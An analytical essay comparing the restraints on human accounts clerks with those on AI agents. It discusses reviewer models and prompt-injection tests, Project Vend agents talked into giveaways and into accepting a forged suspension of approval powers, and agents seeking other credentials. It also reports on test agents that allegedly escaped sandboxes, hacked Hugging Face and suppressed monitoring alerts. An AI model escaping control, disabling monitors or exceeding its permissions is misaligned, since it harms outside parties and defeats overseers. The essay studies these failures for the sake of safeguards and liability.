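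Open dissent from others seems to help people refuse harmful orders. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went on to the maximum voltage. Group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that affected how many went that far.

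Staff may also lack the time to consult a colleague. In interviews for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses said they usually checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, because they feared legal trouble. On busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine.

### How con artists keep a target alone

A fraudster can discourage the target from consulting others by hurrying them, as Dr Smith did, or by demanding secrecy. Someone posing as a director might tell the clerk that a payment is for a confidential takeover, so that asking a colleague would seem like a breach of trust.

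In the 1990s and 2000s, a man posing as a police officer phoned restaurants and got managers to strip-search their staff. He kept them on the phone for long calls, according to Schneier on Security. In a 2004 call to a McDonald's in Kentucky, he told an assistant manager that he had her boss on another line, so she had no apparent reason to ring her boss herself. The hoax collapsed after she asked a maintenance worker to take over and the worker refused to do what the caller wanted. She then rang her boss, who had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer.

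The maintenance worker had not spent hours listening to the caller, and the boss knew a fact that exposed the lie. The assistant manager could have called her boss at the start, but the caller had convinced her that the boss had already been consulted. The false claim of a confirming phone call misleads the accounts agent in the same way.

Surveys of fraud targets also suggest that isolated people are more vulnerable. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam, according to NKyTribune's *BBB Trends*. La Prensa Texas reports that people who had nobody to discuss the offer with were far more likely to become victims. Victims were also lonelier and more likely to be unmarried, widowed or divorced. The consumer brief *Exposed to Scams* (2019) adds that when a third party such as a cashier or bank teller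 intervened, 51% of targets avoided losing money.

This evidence is limited because people who report scams may differ from those who don't, and isolated people may be vulnerable for other reasons, such as financial strain. The 51% figure has no comparison group, and it covers people whom somebody else stopped, most of whom probably hadn't asked for advice. But a bank teller usually sees only targets who have already decided to pay, so saving half of them would be a considerable achievement.

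A fraudster has to make an effort to isolate a clerk from colleagues, but an AI agent handling accounts already works alone unless the company has given it a way to consult, for example, its user, a second model or a supervising agent.

### Asking the user

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask its user before running commands or changing files. This gives the user a chance to stop mistakes, but it also produces many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

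A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but the rate suggests that people read a question more closely when it is rare and covers something they care about.

Anthropic tested users' attention more directly. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

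The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check that would replace most of these requests. These facts don't explain the decline within sessions as easily, since the same kind of tester in the same environment did worse as the requests accumulated. Outside the study, Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

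If an accounts agent asked a manager to approve every invoice, the manager would probably start approving them with little scrutiny. By the time the agent asked about a fraudster's bank account, the manager might have approved forty harmless payments that morning. The request may also repeat the fraudster's story. If the agent writes "Supplier has changed banks, confirmed by telephone", the manager is reading the fraudster's claim in the agent's words. Asking the manager then causes a short delay but adds no information.

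### Two reviewers and one blind spot

A second model doesn't get tired, and a company can have it check every action. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The share of false emails that get past two reviewers is:

first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on the emails the first one missed

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of false emails. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of the emails that got past the first, so 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% get through. If they share a blind spot, the second misses every email the first missed, and 10% get through, the same as with one reviewer. If the second catches half of the first's misses, 5% get through. A company that receives 200 false emails a year would have 2 losses if the reviewers' errors were independent and 20 if they shared a blind spot.

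Human colleagues aren't fully independent either. In *Herding-like behaviour in medical decision making*, Stoffel, Spencer and colleagues (2024) cite earlier evidence that doctors' tendency to follow one another can contribute to medical errors.

Anthropic's study allows a rough test of independence between a person and a model. The company ran the testers' dangerous commands past its automatic check, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply the following results for the 1,053 commands:

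| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, or 11%. The testers caught 6 of these. They caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. Some dangerous commands were evidently hard for both to detect. Adding a tester to the automatic check would have lowered the miss rate only from 11% to 10.4%, mostly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands.

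Anthropic also designed the check so that one deception is less likely to fool both the agent and its reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an injection. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer does not see the file, but it can see that the user never asked the agent to send them. When Anthropic tried showing the reviewer everything, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

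In early tests, the check missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses from real sessions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said, such as an earlier approval of a similar action.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, later made 720 injection attempts against each of several Claude models with the check on, and none succeeded. But attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence of how much the second model adds. In a more informative earlier trial, Apollo Research found attacks that got past the check. Anthropic then gave the check more context about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

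Keeping the deceiver's text from the reviewer also removes information. Suppose the company tells its accounts agent to pay this week's invoices, and the agent proposes to change a supplier's bank details. A reviewer that cannot see the email can usefully point out that nobody asked for the change, but it can't tell whether the supplier has really moved its account. If the company's instructions allow the agent to update supplier records, the reviewer may have no reason to object. The clerk's colleague is valuable because he has not read the email and also knows what the supplier said on Monday.

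### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic tried a supervising agent in a small shop that it ran with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, handled prices, stock and customers. It lost money, partly because mischievous employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which an agent called Seymour Cash managed Claudius, set sales targets and ruled on financial requests.

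Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour, the shop's manager, denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

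Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this explains why they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The second agent had caused a delay but had not caught the problem.

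The manager, Seymour, was also only as reliable as what Claudius told it. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, and they soon persuaded Claudius to give things away. Futurism reports that Seymour stopped the free promotion. One of the testers then showed Claudius forged papers in which a board suspended Seymour's approval powers. According to the Journal's account, carried by To Vima, Claudius told Seymour about the suspension, and Seymour accepted it after discussing it with Claudius, the agent the forger had already fooled.

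Fixed procedures helped more. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic's new instructions made it check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and compares procedures to an institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. However, the shop is weak evidence about any single change because, as in Rank and Jacobson's experiment, several things changed together. Anthropic also upgraded the model, improved the tools and rewrote the instructions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project has since grown into AI-run stores and cafes.

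### Knowing when to ask

A colleague can help only if the clerk or the agent asks. About half of Hofling's compliant nurses never noticed the overdose, so they had no reason to ask anyone. An agent that accepts a false email as genuine is in the same position. A hijacked agent has a reason to avoid asking, because an honest answer would interfere with the attacker's task.

Anthropic's internal records contain cases in which an agent guessed when it could easily have asked. When a user told one agent to "cancel my job", it picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another agent hit a login error and began searching the system for other credentials. A third could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site. In each case, an automatic check blocked the action or was designed to block it.

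A log of failures leaves out the times an agent stopped and asked, so it can't show how often agents ask when they should. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. This roughly indicates how often an agent tries something a cautious colleague would question, though some of those blocks must have been false alarms.

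If, as Schneier and Raghavan argue, models act without asking because of how developers train them, developers can train them to ask more often. But a model could ask too often, and a user who gets a question about every file will soon approve every request without reading it. The agent therefore has to choose which actions to ask about, and a clever fraud makes the action it should ask about look routine.

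An agent doesn't have to recognize when to ask a person if the system around it decides that. Claude Code's automatic check hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, however well the agent thinks it is doing. Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that a drive-through agent should handle only food orders and pass anything else to a manager. In the accounts office, the payment system could refuse every change of bank details until a named colleague had dealt with it, even if the agent was certain that the email was genuine.

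Requiring a colleague to approve changes of bank details makes the company rely less on the agent's judgement and more on the colleague's. These changes are rare enough to check each one properly, and a colleague who rings the supplier on the number already on file gets information that the fraudster can't supply. If the colleague only reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve", the rule just adds another permission request. The company also has to decide what happens when nobody is available. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches its limit of blocked actions, it ends the task. An accounts agent that did the same on a Friday evening would leave a genuine supplier waiting until Monday for its money.

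## Personal liability

Personal liability is the law's power to make a named person pay, lose a licence or go to prison for something that person did. A clerk who changes a supplier's bank details puts her name on the approval, so if the request was false, her employer, the police and perhaps a court know whom to question. Her employer controls whether she is dismissed, but not whether she is held liable. An employer can forgive a clerk who helped it cheat the tax authorities, but a prosecutor can still charge her.

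### What employees risk when the employer pays

Employees seldom pay for the damage they do at work. In most legal systems, employers must compensate outsiders harmed by their staff in the course of work, partly because employers can afford to and partly because they chose who would do the work. They can sometimes recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a lorry driver liable to his employer after he reversed into a fellow worker. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or deliberately misbehaved.

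The accounts clerk's situation resembles a Scottish case, *Peebles Media Group v Reilly* (2019). Patricia Reilly paid out nearly £200,000 after receiving emails that appeared to come from her managing director. The company dismissed her, then sued her for about £108,000 that its bank had not refunded. The court ruled against the company, so Reilly did not have to repay the money, but she had lost her job and had to defend herself against the lawsuit.

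Other forms of liability are harder for an employer to absorb. An employer cannot serve a clerk's prison sentence for theft, and nurses, accountants and lawyers can lose the licence they need to practise anywhere. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after the lawyers vouched for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

There is some evidence that this makes people more careful. In interviews, nurses said they usually checked doctors' orders because they feared legal trouble.

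Employees who were deceived are harder to prosecute, because theft and fraud require dishonesty. Some other offences do not. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff at banks and other regulated firms can go to prison for up to five years if they fail to report money laundering that they had reasonable grounds to suspect. An employee who suspected nothing has a defence if the firm did not train her properly. The offence gives staff a reason to look twice at a transaction that seems fine.

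### Refusing an unlawful order

Employees' personal liability can also protect the public from their employer. A manager who wants to forge invoices may need a clerk to enter them, and the clerk may refuse because following orders is rarely a defence to a crime. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that organisations could lose this safeguard when they replace staff with agents, and it calls an agent that would break the law for whoever directs it an "AI henchman". Its main concern is governments, since an official who wants to abuse power usually needs many other people to cooperate, some of whom will refuse or later testify.

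People refuse less often than this argument might suggest. Most of Milgram's volunteers and Hofling's nurses went a long way towards obeying. But both experiments weakened the sense of personal responsibility. When volunteers asked, Milgram's experimenter said he was responsible for what happened, and the supposed Dr Smith promised the nurses that he would sign the authorisation. This fits the idea that people are more willing to obey when they think somebody else will answer for the act, though neither experiment isolated that effect.

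O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents that refuse to break the most important laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, whoever gives the order. They think the law could place duties on agents without making them legal persons or giving them rights. Developers can therefore choose whether an agent obeys illegal orders, and they already train models to refuse many harmful requests.

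Such a refusal doesn't depend on the agent expecting to be held liable, so it could still work where liability has no effect. But like any commitment to obeying the law, it requires the agent to recognise that something is wrong. A manager could tell the agent that the auditors have approved an odd set of entries, and the agent might believe it. A clerk might believe it too, but she has a reason to ask to see the approval, because she could be held personally liable.

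### The legal feedback loop

Punishment can also teach people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal feedback loop in which a person knows some of the law, acts, bears the consequences, and remembers them when acting again. It uses the American jurist Roscoe Pound's distinction between the law in books, meaning statutes and judgments, and the law in action, meaning the rules that in fact govern people. People learn the law in action from what happens to them and to others. The table shows how the paper applies the loop to four cases.

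| Who acts | Who bears the consequences | How they affect the next act |
|---|---|---|
| An adult | The same adult | The adult remembers them |
| A child | The child and a parent | The parent corrects the child and can supervise at the child's speed |
| A company, through its staff | The company, and sometimes its directors and employees | The staff can be sued, disqualified or dismissed, and adjust what they do |
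| An AI agent | The person or company responsible for it | Somebody has to change the agent, but was absent when it acted |

Like a child, an AI agent has someone else who answers for it. But a parent can physically stop a child, whereas the person responsible for an agent cannot watch thousands of actions taken at a computer's speed. The agent may know a great deal of law from its training, but developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of what deployed copies did.

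Blycha and colleagues conclude that the loop cannot close for an agent without new legal infrastructure, and they propose their own design, which would check each action against legal rules as it happens. They present the loop as an illustration, and its last row is too pessimistic if taken literally. A company that has to pay for its agent's mistake can rewrite the agent's instructions, limit its access or buy a different model. The loop then closes through the company, but slowly, and only if somebody makes the change.

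Companies, like AI agents, have no body to imprison. According to Blycha and colleagues, companies can still be held accountable because every act of a company passes through a person who can suffer for it. This was idealised even before AI agents, since a fine may fall on shareholders after the managers responsible have left, and companies have long used software to act for them. Blycha and colleagues themselves cite *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's highest court held a company to the results of automated trading that no person had specifically authorised or foreseen.

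Still, employees have a personal stake in their work that an agent lacks. Suppose a company has ten accounts clerks reading its emails, each of whom could be fired or prosecuted, and it replaces them with an agent. The only person left who faces those risks may be the manager who chose the agent and set its permissions. She has good reason to choose carefully, but she makes that decision once, perhaps months before a fraudulent email arrives.

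### Who answers for an agent

A company can be held liable when its chatbot misleads a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable" submission, rejected it, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

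Soon after the ruling, the technology site Ars Technica looked for the chatbot on the airline's website and couldn't find it. If the airline removed it because of the ruling, it did so about 15 months after the chatbot's mistake. Other customers could have received the same wrong answer in the meantime.

California has since barred a similar excuse by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make companies liable for everything their agents do, because defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

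The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it considers the product's ability to keep learning after release, as Blycha and colleagues point out. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability to the victim because a third party contributed to the harm, so an attacker's prompt injection would not by itself excuse the manufacturer of a defective agent.

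But the directive lets only natural persons claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work. A company whose AI agent sends a payment to a thief would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on ordinary negligence law.

In a negligence case, much would depend on what the defendant could have foreseen. Nerantzi and Sartor's example was a trading agent whose crime nobody could reasonably have predicted. Blycha and colleagues answer that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. In one precedent they cite, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh knocked a paraffin lamp left by workmen into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. By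 the same reasoning, published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions make it hard for a company to claim surprise when its own agent does so.

It is less settled how developers and deployers should share liability. Blycha and colleagues report that Anthropic told investors, in a registration statement for its planned share offering, that it might face claims over its agents' actions even when a customer had configured or supervised the agent. Some banks have blocked outside agents from their customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are no agreed standards for how a bank should verify an agent or who is liable when it goes wrong. In these cases, uncertainty about liability restrains agents, but it stops honest agents as well as hijacked ones.

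### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious test so far of who is responsible for an AI agent's actions began in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well experimental models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were probably looking for the answers to the evaluation.

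OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea that AI systems ran amok and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

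The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

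The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. A court might count differently, for example by including misleading statements. But on a count like this one, the penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the orders to change its practices and surrender profits would matter much more.

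OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He said the company would continue to work with the attorney general, but Bonta alleges that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

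The allegations remain unproven. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, and there had been no reports of a ruling by then.

The suit also shows that liability for an agent may not reach any individual. California has named two organisations and 100 unidentified defendants, whom it could name later. If a human security tester had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an obvious person to charge. Florida has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a separate suit about ChatGPT's effects on users, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

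### From consequence to next act

The months after the attack show how long it can take for consequences to affect what a developer's agents do.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the recorded activity |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes an account of the incident and promises stronger security |
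| September | California opens a formal investigation and serves a subpoena |
| 20 September | Another agent allegedly escapes during a training run |
| 16 November | California sues |

The September incident came 25 days after OpenAI's promises. According to International Business Times UK's report on the complaint, an agent using an unidentified internal research model escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

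If the allegation is accurate, public embarrassment and the prospect of legal action did not prevent a similar act ten weeks after the first. OpenAI had apparently become better at detecting such acts, since in July it found out only when Hugging Face warned it days later. Its ability to prevent them or to stop a run had improved less.

The episode shows a limit of holding companies responsible. Fear of liability can lead a company's managers to add a monitor or delay a test, but none of that gives the agent in the next training run a reason to hold back. The agent behaves differently only if such measures reach it through its training, instructions or environment. A single episode can't show whether escapes had become rarer without knowing how many runs took place before and after the changes. It also doesn't test whether a judgment deters companies, since California had not yet sued.

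Liability can change a person's behavior faster than an AI agent's, because no engineer has to adjust anything first. A security tester who heard on 16 July that a colleague was under investigation for breaking into Hugging Face would probably think hard about his own work that afternoon.

The July attack mainly involved an experimental internal model with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often agents sold to customers would do the same. But one might expect a developer to watch its models most closely in its own test environment.

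### When a safeguard is worth the money

Liability can protect people even when it takes a long time to follow harm, if the company expects to pay for future harm and buys safeguards before it happens. This depends on whether victims can trace the harm to the company, whether the company can afford to pay them, and whether it can do anything to prevent the harm.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay its clients' suppliers. For £10,000 a year it can buy a system that blocks payments to new accounts until somebody confirms them. Without this system there is a 3% chance each year that a fraudster will steal £1 million of the clients' money. With it the chance is 0.5%. Assume that the firm has to compensate its clients however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. The yearly benefit of the system to the firm is:

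t × (p₀ − p₁) × the smaller of H and A

Here t is the probability that the clients trace the loss to the firm and win, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of theft without and with the system, H is the harm, and A is what the firm can pay. If the firm can pay in full and the clients always trace the loss, the benefit is 2.5% × £1 million = £25,000, and the system is worth buying.

Now suppose the firm has only £200,000. It cannot lose more than that, so the benefit to the firm falls to 2.5% × £200,000 = £5,000. It therefore does not buy the system, although its clients would be better off if it did. The firm is "judgment proof", meaning that it can't pay the damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that judgment-proof parties have too little reason to take care, too much reason to engage in risky activities, and less reason to buy liability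 insurance, since much of what it covers is a loss they would never bear.

The problem is somewhat less severe if the firm is liable only when it was careless. A firm with the system then owes nothing, so the system removes its whole 3% risk of liability rather than 2.5 percentage points of it. The firm would buy the system if it had at least £333,000, compared with £400,000 under strict liability.

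Clerks are nearly always judgment proof too. A clerk with £8,000 in savings cannot repay £1 million, but she can lose her career or, if she took part in the theft, go to prison. Such non-financial sanctions make liability matter to people without money, and the people who set up an agent can face them too. No similar sanctions apply to a shell company that exists only to run an agent.

Harm that is hard to trace affects the formula in the same way as poverty. If clients discover who was responsible only one time in five, the benefit to a wealthy firm is again £5,000. The operator of the matplotlib agent was anonymous for days and could have stayed that way. OpenAI was easy to identify in July because Hugging Face investigated, but the dispute over the counts of 27 and more than 80 incidents is partly about whether outsiders can find out what else happened. The Associated Press reports that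 the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

For liability to deter harm, the company also has to be able to prevent it. The bookkeeping firm can block payments, but the developer has to fix any weakness in the model. If either one paid for everything, the other would have little reason to act, so a sensible rule makes each pay part of the cost.

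The same condition counts against blaming the nearest employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision. A company could make a manager responsible for every payment its agent makes. If she receives hundreds of requests a day and has no time to investigate them, her approval satisfies the lawyers but doesn't make the payments safer. She might even hide the agent's mistakes to avoid blame.

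### Money an agent could lose

An AI agent has no savings from which to pay damages, so it is completely judgment proof. Several proposals would change this by tying assets to the agent. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and people own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would pay for any harm it caused from its own resources, and its owners might also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

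Arbel and colleagues base the deterrent effect on what they call the resource constraint thesis, that an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power whatever it is trying to do. The agents that control an A-corp therefore have a reason to avoid losing these in court. They also have a reason to be careful about which other agents may act in the company's name, because a bad choice could lose the company everything. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, so the survivors would tend to be well organised.

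Holding the A-corp liable for damages has an advantage over threatening an agent that reads email. Once a fraudster has hijacked the email reader, its new task doesn't depend on whether the company loses money. But the agent managing the A-corp has not read the fraudster's email, and the prospect of damages may already have led it to let the email reader view invoices but not make payments. The incentive affects whoever designs the safeguards, as it does when the manager is a person.

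The A-corp proposal is also untested, and it depends on bankruptcies to weed out careless companies, whose victims would bear the losses in the meantime. An A-corp with £20,000 has even less reason to prevent a £1 million theft than the bookkeeping firm with £200,000, and an owner could set up many poorly funded ones. The owners in Arbel and colleagues' proposal are identifiable, which helps, but a court can reach an owner's money only if it finds that the owner could reasonably have acted to prevent the harm.

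Maritime law has dealt with absent owners for centuries. A claimant can sue a ship itself, and if the owners do not appear, a court can have the ship or its cargo seized and sold to pay the claim (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*). Nobody has to believe the ship is a conscious wrongdoer. Leibo, who works at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software, especially if the agent has outlived its owner and earns enough to pay for its own servers.

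Seizing the capital is the more promising half of the idea. A ship is expensive and there is only one of it, so its owner will usually come to court to get it back, whereas an owner who loses one copy of a piece of software can easily start another.

An older model is the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave managed but the master legally owned. If the slave made a contract without the master's authorisation, creditors could generally claim no more than the fund's value. Legal scholars, including Ugo Pagallo in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), have suggested a "digital peculium", in which an owner sets aside money for an agent and is liable for its dealings only up to that amount. The comparison is limited to the legal device.

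Such a cap might encourage people to use agents and let those who deal with one know how much they can safely risk. A supplier could refuse a £50,000 order from an agent with a £5,000 fund. But in the formula the fund replaces A, so the cap makes a wealthy owner behave as if he were judgment proof. That may be acceptable to a supplier who knew the limit and chose to trade, but it is much harder to justify to Hugging Face, which had no agreement with the agents that attacked it. Roman law made a similar distinction. When a slave committed a wrong such as theft, the master could not limit his liability to the fund and had to pay the damages or hand the slave over.

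Compulsory insurance would leave less of the loss with the victims. If the bookkeeping firm had to insure its clients' whole £1 million, a fair premium would be at least £30,000 a year without the payment block and about £5,000 with it. The £25,000 saving would justify spending £10,000 on the block, even for the firm with only £200,000. The firm would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because its own expected loss without insurance or the block is 3% × £200,000 = £6,000 a year.

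Insurers would first have to estimate the 3% and the 0.5%. They can do this for fires and car crashes because they have millions of records, but for agents they have tests in which the measured success rate depends heavily on who is attacking. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from hundreds of firms in the same week, so insurers would have to charge extra or limit how many users of one model they cover.

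## Do the missing restraints justify tighter limits on agents?

Liability and insurance can make a company careful about its accounts agent, but they don't settle how much the company should let the agent do. The clerk could change a supplier's bank details and send a large payment on her own authority. If the restraints on her matter, an agent that takes over her job without them should have less freedom than she had. The argument for this has five steps.

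1. Losses from fraud and error depend on people's restraints and on formal controls together.
2. Organisations set the controls on a human job on the assumption that the person doing it is restrained.
3. Agents have these restraints weakly or not at all.
4. Whatever replaces the restraints inside the model, such as trained habits or warnings in the prompt, can give way to the same text that hijacks the agent.
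5. An architectural limit holds whatever the agent has been persuaded of.

The conclusion is that an agent needs tighter architectural limits than a person in the same job.

### Locks and police

The idea that restraints and controls work together is older than AI agents. *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), by Butler Lampson of Microsoft, argues that people put up with houses that are easy to burgle and credit cards that are easy to forge because everyday security depends on value, locks and punishment. A burglar makes the same calculation as Becker's offender. The police catch enough burglars to make burglary a poor living, so a lock only has to keep out casual intruders. Safe deposit boxes protect valuables much better, but they are so expensive and inconvenient that people keep few things in them.

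Lampson mentions that in many places people leave their houses unlocked, while in Manhattan they may fit two or three locks to the front door. The number of locks evidently depends on how much people trust those around them. Employers probably set spending limits in much the same way, although few write down their reasons. Baltimore's accounts department had no safeguards for verifying a supplier's details. Perhaps managers expected staff to notice a false request, or nobody had thought about it.

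Lampson says avoiding mistakes matters more in national security because no police or courts can punish the attackers. The argument about agents is similar, since stronger locks are needed where punishment is missing. But Lampson meant the punishment of outsiders who break in. Giving the clerk's job to an agent leaves the fraudster as easy to jail as before and only removes the pressure on whoever handles his email.

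The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has a more general account. In *The New Chicago School* (1998), he set out to combine economists' explanations of what regulates behaviour with ones based on social norms. His book *Code* describes four constraints on a person: law, norms, the market and architecture (how a place or system is built). In a passage quoted in *What things regulate*, he calls regulation "the sum of these four constraints" and says each can support or oppose the others.

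| Constraint | Its effect on the clerk | What is left when an agent has her job |
|---|---|---|
| Law | She could face prosecution or a lawsuit | The company could be liable, but nothing happens to the instance |
| Norms | Her colleagues would think less of her | Habits that the developer trained into the model |
| Market | She could lose her wages and struggle to find another job | The developer or deployer could lose customers |
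| Architecture | The payment system refuses transfers above her limit | The same refusal |

Law, norms and the market constrain an agent less than a human insider, but it doesn't follow that architecture must constrain it more by the same amount. Nobody can measure the four in common units, and suspicion has no obvious place among them because it is a skill rather than a pressure. Constraints can also undermine one another. For example, a manager who knows that the payment system has a cap may check payments below it less carefully.

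### When to prevent rather than punish

Shavell, who analysed the judgment-proof problem, also worked out when the law should stop people from doing something and when it should punish them afterwards. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) classifies enforcement methods by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention, and who intervenes. Shavell's book chapter *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) compares these methods in more detail.

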